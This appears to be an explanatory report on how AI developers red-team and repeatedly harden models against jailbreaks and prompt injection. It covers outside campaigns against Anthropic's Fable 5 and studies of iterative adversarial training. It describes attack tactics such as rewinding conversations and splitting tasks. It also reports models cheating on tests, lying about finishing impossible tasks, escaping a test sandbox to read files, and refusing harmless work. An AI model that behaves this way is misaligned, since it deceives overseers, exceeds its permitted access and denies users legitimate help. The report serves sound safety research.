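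A fixed list of prompts also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, or it could be higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. OpenAI ran a second test with attackers that adapt over several turns, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

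Results on prompt injection show how much the number of attempts matters. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's interests. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, used 1,810 selected attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that published only the 99.79% figure would make its model look much more secure than if it published both results. However, the two tests also used different attacks, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole gap.

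A refusal rate also counts every failure equally, although an attacker can do more with a jailbreak of a more capable model. The security lab Irregular tested both models on finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. An attacker who gets past Astra's safeguards therefore gets a model that is much better at hacking, and part of the improvement in refusals only offsets this.

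Finally, a model can score well on jailbreak tests by refusing too much. OpenAI acknowledges that this may explain some of the results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, which refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts. Astra's 91.5% should be read alongside the 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks it completed for ordinary users.

### Google DeepMind's version

OpenAI's account is mostly about attacks and fixes. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, propose that the developer first describe how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, and test whether the model is capable enough to help. If it is, the developer adds mitigations and writes a detailed argument for why they should reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The red team then looks for the assumptions this argument depends on and tries to show that they are false.

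Suppose a developer argues that a person seeking help with a nerve agent would lose their account before getting enough information to make one. This argument relies on three assumptions: the classifier flags most of the person's questions, the developer acts on those flags quickly, and a banned person cannot easily open another account. A red team that only wrote jailbreaks would test only the first assumption. A red team that tested all three would also try to open new accounts and would time the developer's response. It may find that the classifier withstands jailbreaks but that banned users can easily sign up again.

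Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team unfair advantages, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. The developer might give the team full knowledge of the mitigations, or loosen the classifiers' thresholds to make the system easier to attack. If the team still fails, the developer has a margin of safety. OpenAI's use of privileged access follows the same reasoning. Shah and colleagues also recommend separating the red team from the people who build the mitigations, since colleagues may share blind spots.

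The procedure can lead to two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot help enough to cause the harm. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the model is capable and relies on stress tests to show that the mitigations are strong enough. Shah and colleagues admit that the red-teamed case has a gap, because red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but researchers do not yet know how to convert that difficulty into an overall level of risk. If a red team needs 200 hours to find a jailbreak, for instance, somebody still has to judge how many people would spend 200 hours and what they would do next. OpenAI has more recently moved towards the same format, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration that the company is building towards.

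Google's system has much the same layers as OpenAI's. Google (2026) describes fixing problems inside the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and outside it with filters and extra instructions that steer the model in certain situations. Google also automates much of its red-teaming, and reports that constant automated attacks by its Gemini team have significantly improved Gemini's protection against prompt injection.

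Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes how Google applied this approach to a model it launched in October 2026. The report covers training, safeguards that operate while the model answers, account enforcement and trusted access. For misuse in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological harm, Google evaluated the coverage of its safeguards (roughly, how much harmful subject matter they protect against) separately from their robustness to jailbreaks. This separation is sensible because a system may be hard to jailbreak on the topics it protects but have no protection on a neighbouring one, which jailbreak training would not fix. Google also had independent external testers assess the model in several areas of risk.

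OpenAI gave the public Astra with heavy cyber safeguards and gave a limited group of defenders fuller access, while Google started with the defenders. It first offered Argon without cyber guardrails to vetted security teams through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers would get it later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). At the end of October, Google also gave its next model to defenders first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Releasing a model to defenders first gives them time to repair flaws before attackers can use the same model, and gives Google more time to work on the public safeguards. Until the public release, safety depends heavily on Google choosing the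 right defenders and on those defenders keeping their accounts secure.

### What the developers disclose

To judge the cycle, a reader needs to know how many rounds a developer ran, what failed in each and what the developer changed. OpenAI publishes only part of this for Astra. It mentions new rounds of red-teaming but not how many. It reports that attackers found additional jailbreaks, but not how many or how long each took to find, and it mentions "mitigations" without saying which layer of safeguards they changed. Its 59% and 91.5% figures come from two models that differ in much more than their safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one fix. OpenAI withholds the fuller account, an internal Safeguards Report, partly because some of its contents could help attackers.

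That is a fair reason to keep the jailbreaks secret but a weaker one to withhold counts, since an attacker would gain little from learning, for example, that the first round found thirty serious jailbreaks and the last found two. Meta published similar figures for Llama 2 in 2023, including hourly rates of successful attacks and results from re-running old ones. Astra is far more dangerous than Llama 2 and was tested far more, yet outsiders know less about whether successive rounds of testing were finding fewer problems.

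Google's disclosures have grown much longer. In 2025 it published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, a governance expert, who complained that the card lacked details such as red-teaming results and suspected that Google had not finished its tests. After Gemini 3 appeared later that year, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Google had not named its outside testers, so nobody could check its account with them. The report on Gemini 4 Argon runs to more than 90 pages. Eight of them cover the misuse safeguards, organized by type of test and area of risk, with no separate section on successive rounds. This makes it easier to learn how the final system performed than how it improved.

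## What do outside red-teamers find before release?

Developers publish little about their own rounds of testing, so outside testers often provide the best record of what failed and how long it took to break. Their results usually appear in the developer's system card, sometimes in the testers' own words. One of the fullest sets is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026. It covers seven outside campaigns against the model's cybersecurity safeguards, with widely varying results. UK government experts found a partial jailbreak within hours, while bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts on similar safeguards and succeeded twice.

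### Who the outside testers are

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body whose staff include specialists in attacking AI systems. According to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute does this work because governments need to understand the risks of AI and developers need help securing their systems. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's job as working with American developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks. CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and NIST announced that it planned to advise both companies on safety together with UK AISI.

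Government testers know things that an AI company would struggle to learn by itself. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Anthropic also built a classifier to detect nuclear weapons misuse with help from the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

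Contractors are companies that a developer pays to attack a model, often on tasks the developer chooses. Bounty hunters typically earn a reward only if they succeed. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties produce many varied reports from a wide range of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

Outsiders are also further removed from the people who built the safeguards than the separate internal red team that Shah and colleagues recommended. But they can attack only what the developer gives them access to, and only for as long as the developer allows.

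Outside red-teamers also find faults unrelated to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in UK AISI's hacking tests. On one impossible task, it ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A partner that tested Mythos 5.1, a later Anthropic model, saw it exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

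### How Anthropic set up the Fable 5 tests

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, at first those defending critical software. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations. A second language model examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model.

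These safeguards matter a lot because an attacker who gets past Fable 5's classifiers gains access to the skills of Mythos 5. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Mythos 5, without safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

The classifiers reliably catch someone who makes no effort to hide. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The model may therefore have done some useful work before the flag.

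The red-teamers tried to avoid detection. For most of the campaigns, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

Anthropic also distinguished universal jailbreaks from task-specific ones, which unlock a single task. It worries more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker can reuse them. OpenAI agrees, and adds that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so if an attacker needs a new jailbreak for each turn, the effort grows quickly and the model's work gets worse.

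Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### What each campaign found

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, parts of multi-step attacks |
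| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
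| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | No tasks completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks on single requests | No harmful answers |

UK AISI chose its own methods, which combined manual and automated jailbreaking with questions from cybersecurity experts. Its first jailbreak got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The team then extended it to agentic work, in which the model uses software tools over many steps. The model sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row, but the team could not reliably get it to finish a long task. The team was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model, so the result is a lower bound on what the attack could achieve. UK AISI warned against using the number of hours it spent to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had little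 time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

Gray Swan, the security company that later tested Astra for prompt injection, ran the two bounties with Anthropic. Participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, as long as the important reasoning came from the model under attack. Both successes in the public bounty were on simpler tasks that also have defensive uses, and each needed an approach tailored to that task.

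Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 public attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Most were therefore probably quick tries or small variations, unlike the sustained work of an expert team. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. People who are paid only when they succeed may give up early on a hard target, so a bounty may record few successes partly because few people kept trying.

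Trajectory Labs got further than the other contractors. It had developed one of its approaches against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It could then use Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. This is the only Fable 5 campaign that shows how long an attacker with a working method needs to adapt it to changed safeguards. The company spent roughly another five days on a published technique, which produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on agentic tasks. Neither approach gave it a universal jailbreak.

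10a Labs noticed that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of its work as well as to suspicious words. This is encouraging because attackers often split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, but the evidence comes from 20 hours on a single task. ALICE found that the safeguards treated borderline requests inconsistently. This suggests an unclear boundary more than a jailbreak, because ALICE never got the model to complete a task that Anthropic wanted to block.

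### Anthropic's own automated attacker

Anthropic also attacked Fable 5 with a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing. This attacker could run the target for up to 400 turns. If the safeguards blocked it, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, and it could break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5.

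The drop is large, and the attacker could do things that the bounty hunters could not. But Anthropic built this attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, and it repeatedly added attacks from its internal automated red-teamers to the classifiers' training data. Anthropic does not say whether it kept any attacks out of that data for the final test. The fall to 5%, like the 75% reduction for Phi-3, may therefore partly show that the classifiers had learned to recognise this attacker's methods.

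The tasks were also short. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying that some were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. Trajectory Labs' Firefox exploit does not contradict this, but only because the company attacked Opus 4.8 rather than the production version of Fable 5.

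Part of the improvement came from blocking more requests overall. Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

### Why the results differ

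The unnamed partner and UK AISI both tested the launch safeguards with single harmful requests. The partner tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and none worked. UK AISI developed its own jailbreaks and got answers within hours. The results most likely differed because Anthropic had prepared for the public jailbreaks, as any developer would, which made the partner's test close to a regression test.

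The ability to rewind, which Anthropic's automated attacker had and the bounty hunters did not, also makes a big difference on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each one. If a single block ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An attacker who can go back and retry only the blocked step needs about 56 tries in total (50 ÷ 0.9). Real steps are not independent, and a developer may ban an account that keeps setting off warnings, but the same safeguards can look nearly unbreakable in a test without rewinding and weak in a test that allows it.

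The bounty hunters also could not reach the model through an API, so they could not run the highly automated attacks that a well-equipped attacker would use. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its reasons for caution. It also notes that the private bounty's identity checks and short duration reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

Most of the other attempts were on Opus 4.8, as a stand-in for Fable 5. In the public bounty, it had the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. But the probe reads activations, which differ between models, so an attack that failed on Opus 4.8 might have succeeded on Fable 5, or the reverse. Opus 4.8 is also much worse at hacking. This should not have affected results on the chosen tasks, because even older models could usually do them. But a test on Opus 4.8 can't show what an attacker could achieve with the same jailbreak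 on Fable 5, whose skills were the reason for the safeguards.

The testers counted different things as success. UK AISI reported answers to single questions, while the bounties rewarded completed tasks. The institute's first jailbreak might have earned nothing in the bounty, even though it was the start of the most successful attack on the model. In its launch statement, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic used the strictest definition and said that neither the bounty hunters nor the outside red-teaming organisations had found a universal jailbreak. The statement is consistent with the system card, but it did not mention that government experts had a partial jailbreak and were still extending it.

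The lack of a shared definition of a jailbreak became a public problem within days of Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic disputed a claim that someone had jailbroken the model, according to SecurityWeek. When Anthropic re-released the model after temporarily withdrawing it, the company proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack and how easy it is to find.

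Under this scale, a jailbreak's rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have rated highly, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The two successes in the public bounty would probably rate low, since they worked only on simple tasks. UK AISI's jailbreak is harder to rate because the institute had not finished developing it.

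### What deeper access allowed in 2025

Two collaborations from the previous year show what government testers can do with more time and access. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute attacked prototypes and OpenAI then strengthened them. The teams met about once a week.

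OpenAI gave the institute access that a real attacker would not have. It shared its internal policies on biological misuse, models with some of the guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off individual protections so that testers could examine the others separately, and disabled the system that bans accounts.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining its classifiers. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration, so a red team that tested only the model would have missed them. These flaws let harmful material bypass the moderation system on its way in or out.

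UK AISI reported that, by the end, finding a universal jailbreak of the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This is a good outcome, reported by the people who carried out the attacks. But neither organisation published how long a jailbreak took at the start and at the end, so outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved.

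Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI similar access to its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. This access included versions of the models with no, partial and full protection, so testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. They could also see the scores the classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell whether a change had brought them closer to success.

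One of the testers' universal jailbreaks got harmful conversations past Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic decided the problem was larger than this one attack and restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September 2025, Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards. It published no dates or success rates for the individual fixes.

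Six hours of work by an expert who can see classifier scores may equal weeks of work by a criminal who can't, so a quick jailbreak found with this access is less alarming than it sounds. The restrictions on the Fable 5 bounty, by contrast, made the safeguards look stronger than they would against an attacker with an API. Developers therefore need to report what access testers had as well as how many hours they worked, but Anthropic does not specify how much inside information UK AISI had about Fable 5.

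### Fixes and re-tests

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team had access before launch but attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The fix took one business day, the fastest in these accounts.

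CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. The finding depended on having experts in both conventional hacking and AI on the same team. OpenAI could probably act so quickly because the flaws were in conventional software. OpenAI doesn't mention a re-test by CAISI.

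Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave UK AISI for re-testing had a configuration problem. UK AISI therefore could not check whether the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

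Outside contractors had also run their own campaigns against the cyber safeguards, and the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had found and OpenAI had verified. This regression test covered only the contractors' attacks, so it doesn't show whether UK AISI's attack, or a variation on it, would still have worked.

Xander Davies of UK AISI reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models, though his team had still broken every system it tested. More capable models were not much more resistant, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

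For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, OpenAI promised to reproduce, mitigate and re-test every reported jailbreak. It also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100. UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security company Penligent. The jailbroken model appeared to perform as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

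## Do the fixes hold beyond the tests they were made for?

If a model refuses a jailbreak that its developer has fixed, this shows that the fix works against that jailbreak, but it is much weaker evidence that the fix will work against new ones. This is the main technical doubt about the break-fix cycle. After several rounds, the attack success rate may have fallen because the model is harder to attack in general, or because it has learned to recognise the attacks its developer already knew about. A regression test can give the same result in both cases.

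Suppose that after a round of fixes, known attacks succeed 5% of the time and new ones 40% of the time. The developer re-runs the known attacks and reports 5%. If half of the attacks people use in practice are new, the true rate is:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

This is more than four times the reported figure. The true rate would be 8.5% if one attack in ten were new, and 36.5% if nine in ten were. The share of new attacks will probably grow after the fix, because attackers give up on methods that have stopped working.

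Regression tests are still worth running because retraining can undo earlier fixes. But a developer also needs a held-out test. Without one, a figure like the 75% reduction for Phi-3 is hard to interpret.

How much a held-out test shows depends on what the developer held out. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes repeated training of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The pool of attacks that still worked shrank from 5,784, covering 99 harmful behaviours, to 11, covering 9. The paper counts this only as progress on the training set and measures attack success rates on a separate set of 100 behaviours. Using a separate set is good practice, but most of the attack methods were the same in both sets. The results are therefore better evidence of how the model handles new harmful requests than of how it handles new kinds of jailbreak.

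### Experiments with repeated rounds

Several research teams have studied repeated red-teaming by replacing the human red team with an attacking model that trains alongside the target. In each round, the attacker learns from the prompts that worked, and the target learns to answer such prompts safely. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this with a large Meta model, *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) with a smaller one, and *MTSA* in conversations of up to five turns. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) repaired a model once and then attacked it again.

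| Study | Model | Rounds | Attack success rate, before and after | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | LLaMA-65B | 4 | 31.4% to 4.8% (automatic scoring); 17.2% to 8.0% (human reviewers) | Helpfulness 3–4% lower in round 4 than in round 1 |
| Diao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 3 | 62.2% to 7.0% | Chat benchmark score rose from 7.09 to 7.45 |
| *MTSA* | Zephyr-7B | 3 | 74.5% to 23.5% | Chat benchmark score steady, 6.76 to 6.78 |
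| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 1 repair, then a new attack | 63.5% to 4.3% | Wrongful refusals rose from 7% to 10% |

These improvements are large and have small drawbacks, but they depend heavily on who attacks the model and who scores its responses. Ge and colleagues used the same scoring model to choose the target's training data and to measure the result, so the target could learn to get better scores without becoming equally safe. Forbidden responses fell by 85% according to the scoring model, but by only about 54% according to human reviewers.

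The results also depended on which prompts were used. In the second round, the scorer found forbidden responses to 10.1% of the prompts Ge and colleagues had reserved for testing, but to 31.9% of the attacker's newest prompts. By the fourth round, the rate for the attacker's prompts had also dropped, to 10.2%. The team stopped there because the loop no longer produced enough training data. They suggested that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, such as human red-teaming.

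Diao and colleagues show this problem most clearly. They kept every version of the attacker and tested each one against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
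| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds of fixes, the original attacker's success rate had fallen from 54.9% to 3.1%, but the newest attacker still succeeded 74.0% of the time against the final target, which had never trained on that attacker's prompts. A developer who only re-ran the original attacker's attacks would miss this and think the problem nearly solved. When each target faced the attacker from its own round, the success rates were 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%, so by this measure the fixes brought no improvement against an attacker that kept adapting.

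Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which went through extensive human red-teaming, looked only slightly safer than the final target on the fixed test, with a rate of 5.5% against 7.0%. Against the newest attacker, its rate was 17.7%, while the final target's was 74.0%. The fixed test barely showed this gap, though part of the gap arises because the attacker had trained against earlier versions of Diao and colleagues' target and not against Meta's model.

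A high attack success rate can also overstate the danger. *CHASE* (2026) reports that over three cycles the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, while the average rating of how convincing its successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Increasingly, the attacker succeeded only with prompts that had lost much of their original harmful purpose. Diao and colleagues used a classifier that labelled each response safe or unsafe, so their 74% may include many responses of little use to an attacker.

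Diao and colleagues' experiment also bears on whether repeated rounds achieve more than one large round, which Microsoft's Phi-3 work left open. They trained a copy of the original target once on the data from all three rounds. On the fixed test, 26.8% of attacks succeeded against this copy, compared with 7.0% against the model trained in stages, and the copy also did worse on the chat benchmark. This is direct evidence for repeated rounds, but the later data included responses written by improved versions of the target, which may have suited the copy less well. The team also did not report how the copy fared against the newest attacker.

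The *MTSA* results are more encouraging about new attacks. Two published multi-turn methods not used in training succeeded against the original Zephyr model 43.5% and 57.5% of the time. After three rounds, these rates fell to 12.5% and 19.5%. Both methods work through a conversation, as the training attacks do, so the results show that protection can extend to similar methods. The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. In its main table, the score for wrongful refusals improves from 0.283 to 0.231, but its text describes a 5.62% increase.

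Liang and colleagues tried to fix a deeper cause of harmful answers: errors in the reward model, which developers often use to score a model's answers during training. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, training can make the target model more likely to produce similar answers. The team looked for prompts that exposed failures in the target model, the reward model or both. They retrained the reward model first, then used it to retrain the target. One full pass took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

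The later fall from 63.5% to 4.3% is impressive, but Liang and colleagues don't report changing the type of attack for the second round. Their attacker built single messages from a fixed list of topics, goals, roles and tactics, and they acknowledge that the method may miss long conversations and was not designed to stop some specialised jailbreaks. They also argue that removing the last few failures would sharply increase over-refusal. In another of their tests, leaving out the training examples meant to prevent over-refusal raised wrongful refusals from 10% to 19%.

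Later rounds bring smaller gains. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), most of the improvement came in the first two rounds, and the results levelled off near the fourth. *EvoDefense* (2026) compared one, two, five and ten rounds of an external defence that doesn't retrain the model. On one Qwen model, a second round cut the success rate of an attack called PAIR from 8.1% to 2.8%. Another attack's success rate was 4.4% in the first two rounds and 6.6% in the fifth, though a change that small could be chance. If a developer's results level off, there may be no weaknesses left, or its attacker may be unable to find the ones that remain.

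### When the attack comes from another family

*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests that second possibility. Its starting point is that regulations require developers of frontier AI to evaluate safety repeatedly but leave the details open. The study checks a hardened model at three increasingly strict levels, and the model looks worse at each.

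The least strict test is whether the defender learns to resist the attacker it trains with. When the two trained at the same time, attack success fell steadily and reached safe levels within three rounds, whether the attacker learned by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning over several turns. A developer that stopped testing here could publish this as a good result.

At the next level, the defender faces attacks from other families, meaning groups of attacks that share a method. The study used PAIR, Crescendo and AutoDAN, three published families of automated jailbreak attacks. It trained defenders against one family at a time, then attacked them with families they had not trained on. Those attacks still succeeded at double-digit rates. A defender could therefore pass a test made of PAIR attacks absent from its training data and still be easy to break with another method.

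Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, offer an explanation. They treat prompts as points in a space where similar prompts lie close together, and assume that training on one prompt protects the model against everything within a distance ε of it. Let D be the set of prompts the developer has trained on and E the set that an evaluator sends. The evaluator's miss ratio is the share of its attacks that the training does not cover:

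r = (attacks in E farther than ε from every prompt in D) / (all attacks in E)

If the evaluator reuses old attacks, every prompt in E is already in D, so r is zero however small ε is. A perfect score on a regression test therefore gives no information about how far the protection extends.

Developers usually add variations of each attack to the training data, but generating more variations helps only if they land near the attacks that people will actually use. In the same model, suppose five possible attacks are spaced evenly around a circle of length 1, and the developer makes each variation by moving a known attack 1/3 of the way round. The nearest of the other attacks is 2/5 of the way round, so the variation misses it by 1/15. If ε is smaller than 1/15, variations never protect against an unseen attack, and the developer has to wait until the evaluator has used all five. If ε is larger,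 each variation can cover an attack that the evaluator has not yet sent.

Wang and colleagues then looked for this pattern in three real models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained each on 47 jailbreak prompts and tested it on 2,999 others, with ten replies to each. All three refused more often when a test prompt was close to a training prompt. Their scores on a general knowledge exam changed by no more than two percentage points, so damage to the models does not explain the pattern. However, the fine-tuning was very light, and a frontier developer would train far more heavily and on far more than 47 prompts. The effects of heavier training might extend to prompts further from the training ones.

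*Antares-Smaug* (2026) found a similar pattern with more families. A model trained on four families of attack was tested on nine others. For two of the training families, which relied on inserted sentences, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.4%. For three unseen families that also relied on inserted sentences, it fell from 33.4% to 3.4%. But for a group of unseen families that relied on unusual characters or large amounts of added text, it fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%. In one variant of the experiment, training on a single family raised the success rate of one unseen family by 6.2 percentage points. Knowing only that an attack was absent from the training data therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether it will succeed, since protection spread almost completely to some unseen attacks and hardly at all to others.

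### Why no mix of training data passed every check

One response is to train against several families at once, but no training mix that the ICML study tested passed all three of its checks. The study tried this at its strictest level, varying the share of harmless examples in the training data. It checked each version for direct safety (whether it refuses plain harmful requests), refusals of harmless requests, and robustness across families.

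*MAGIC* (2026) shows how severe this conflict can be. It compares several ways of hardening Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tests, one with disguised harmful requests and the other with harmless requests written in the same style.

| Version | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 99.2% |
| Only the defender trained | 2.8% | 68.0% |
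| Attacker and defender trained together, basic version | 4.1% | 84.0% |
| Attacker and defender trained together, recommended version | 28.1% | 95.6% |

The version that blocked the most attacks also refused almost a third of the harmless requests that resembled attacks. The recommended version answered nearly all of those requests but let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Ranking the hardened versions by attacks blocked gives the opposite order from ranking them by harmless requests answered.

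Regulators and customers could easily approve a model that is not robust if they run only some of the checks. Suppose an auditor tests only direct safety and harmless refusals, and a model refuses 99% of plain harmful requests while answering 97% of harmless ones. The model passes, even if an unfamiliar family of jailbreaks works 30% of the time. In the ICML study, two of the three possible pairs of checks let through versions that were not robust, with no sign of a problem.

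The study therefore proposes that developers report all three results together for the same version of a model. This would stop a developer from quoting the safety score of a strict version next to the over-refusal score of a lenient one. The study also proposes adding a field, "hardened_against", to the model card, a public document that describes a model. The field would list the attack families the developer had certified that version against. If it listed only PAIR, a reader would know not to assume protection against Crescendo. According to the study, both proposals fit Articles 9 and 13 of the EU's AI Act, which deal with risk management and transparency.

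A list of families could help attackers choose a method, but they can already learn which ones work by trying several. A bigger difficulty is deciding where one family ends and another begins. In the *Antares-Smaug* experiment, three families that were new to the model behaved almost like ones it had trained on. A developer could lengthen its list by naming several closely related families. The list would therefore be more useful if it included a success rate for each family and a result for at least one family left out of training.

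The study's finding is also limited to the mixes it tried and to fixes that retrain the model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers might pass all three checks by adding classifiers or account limits. It would then have to test the classifiers on unfamiliar families too, because classifiers also learn from examples.

### Misbehaviour that starts with the model

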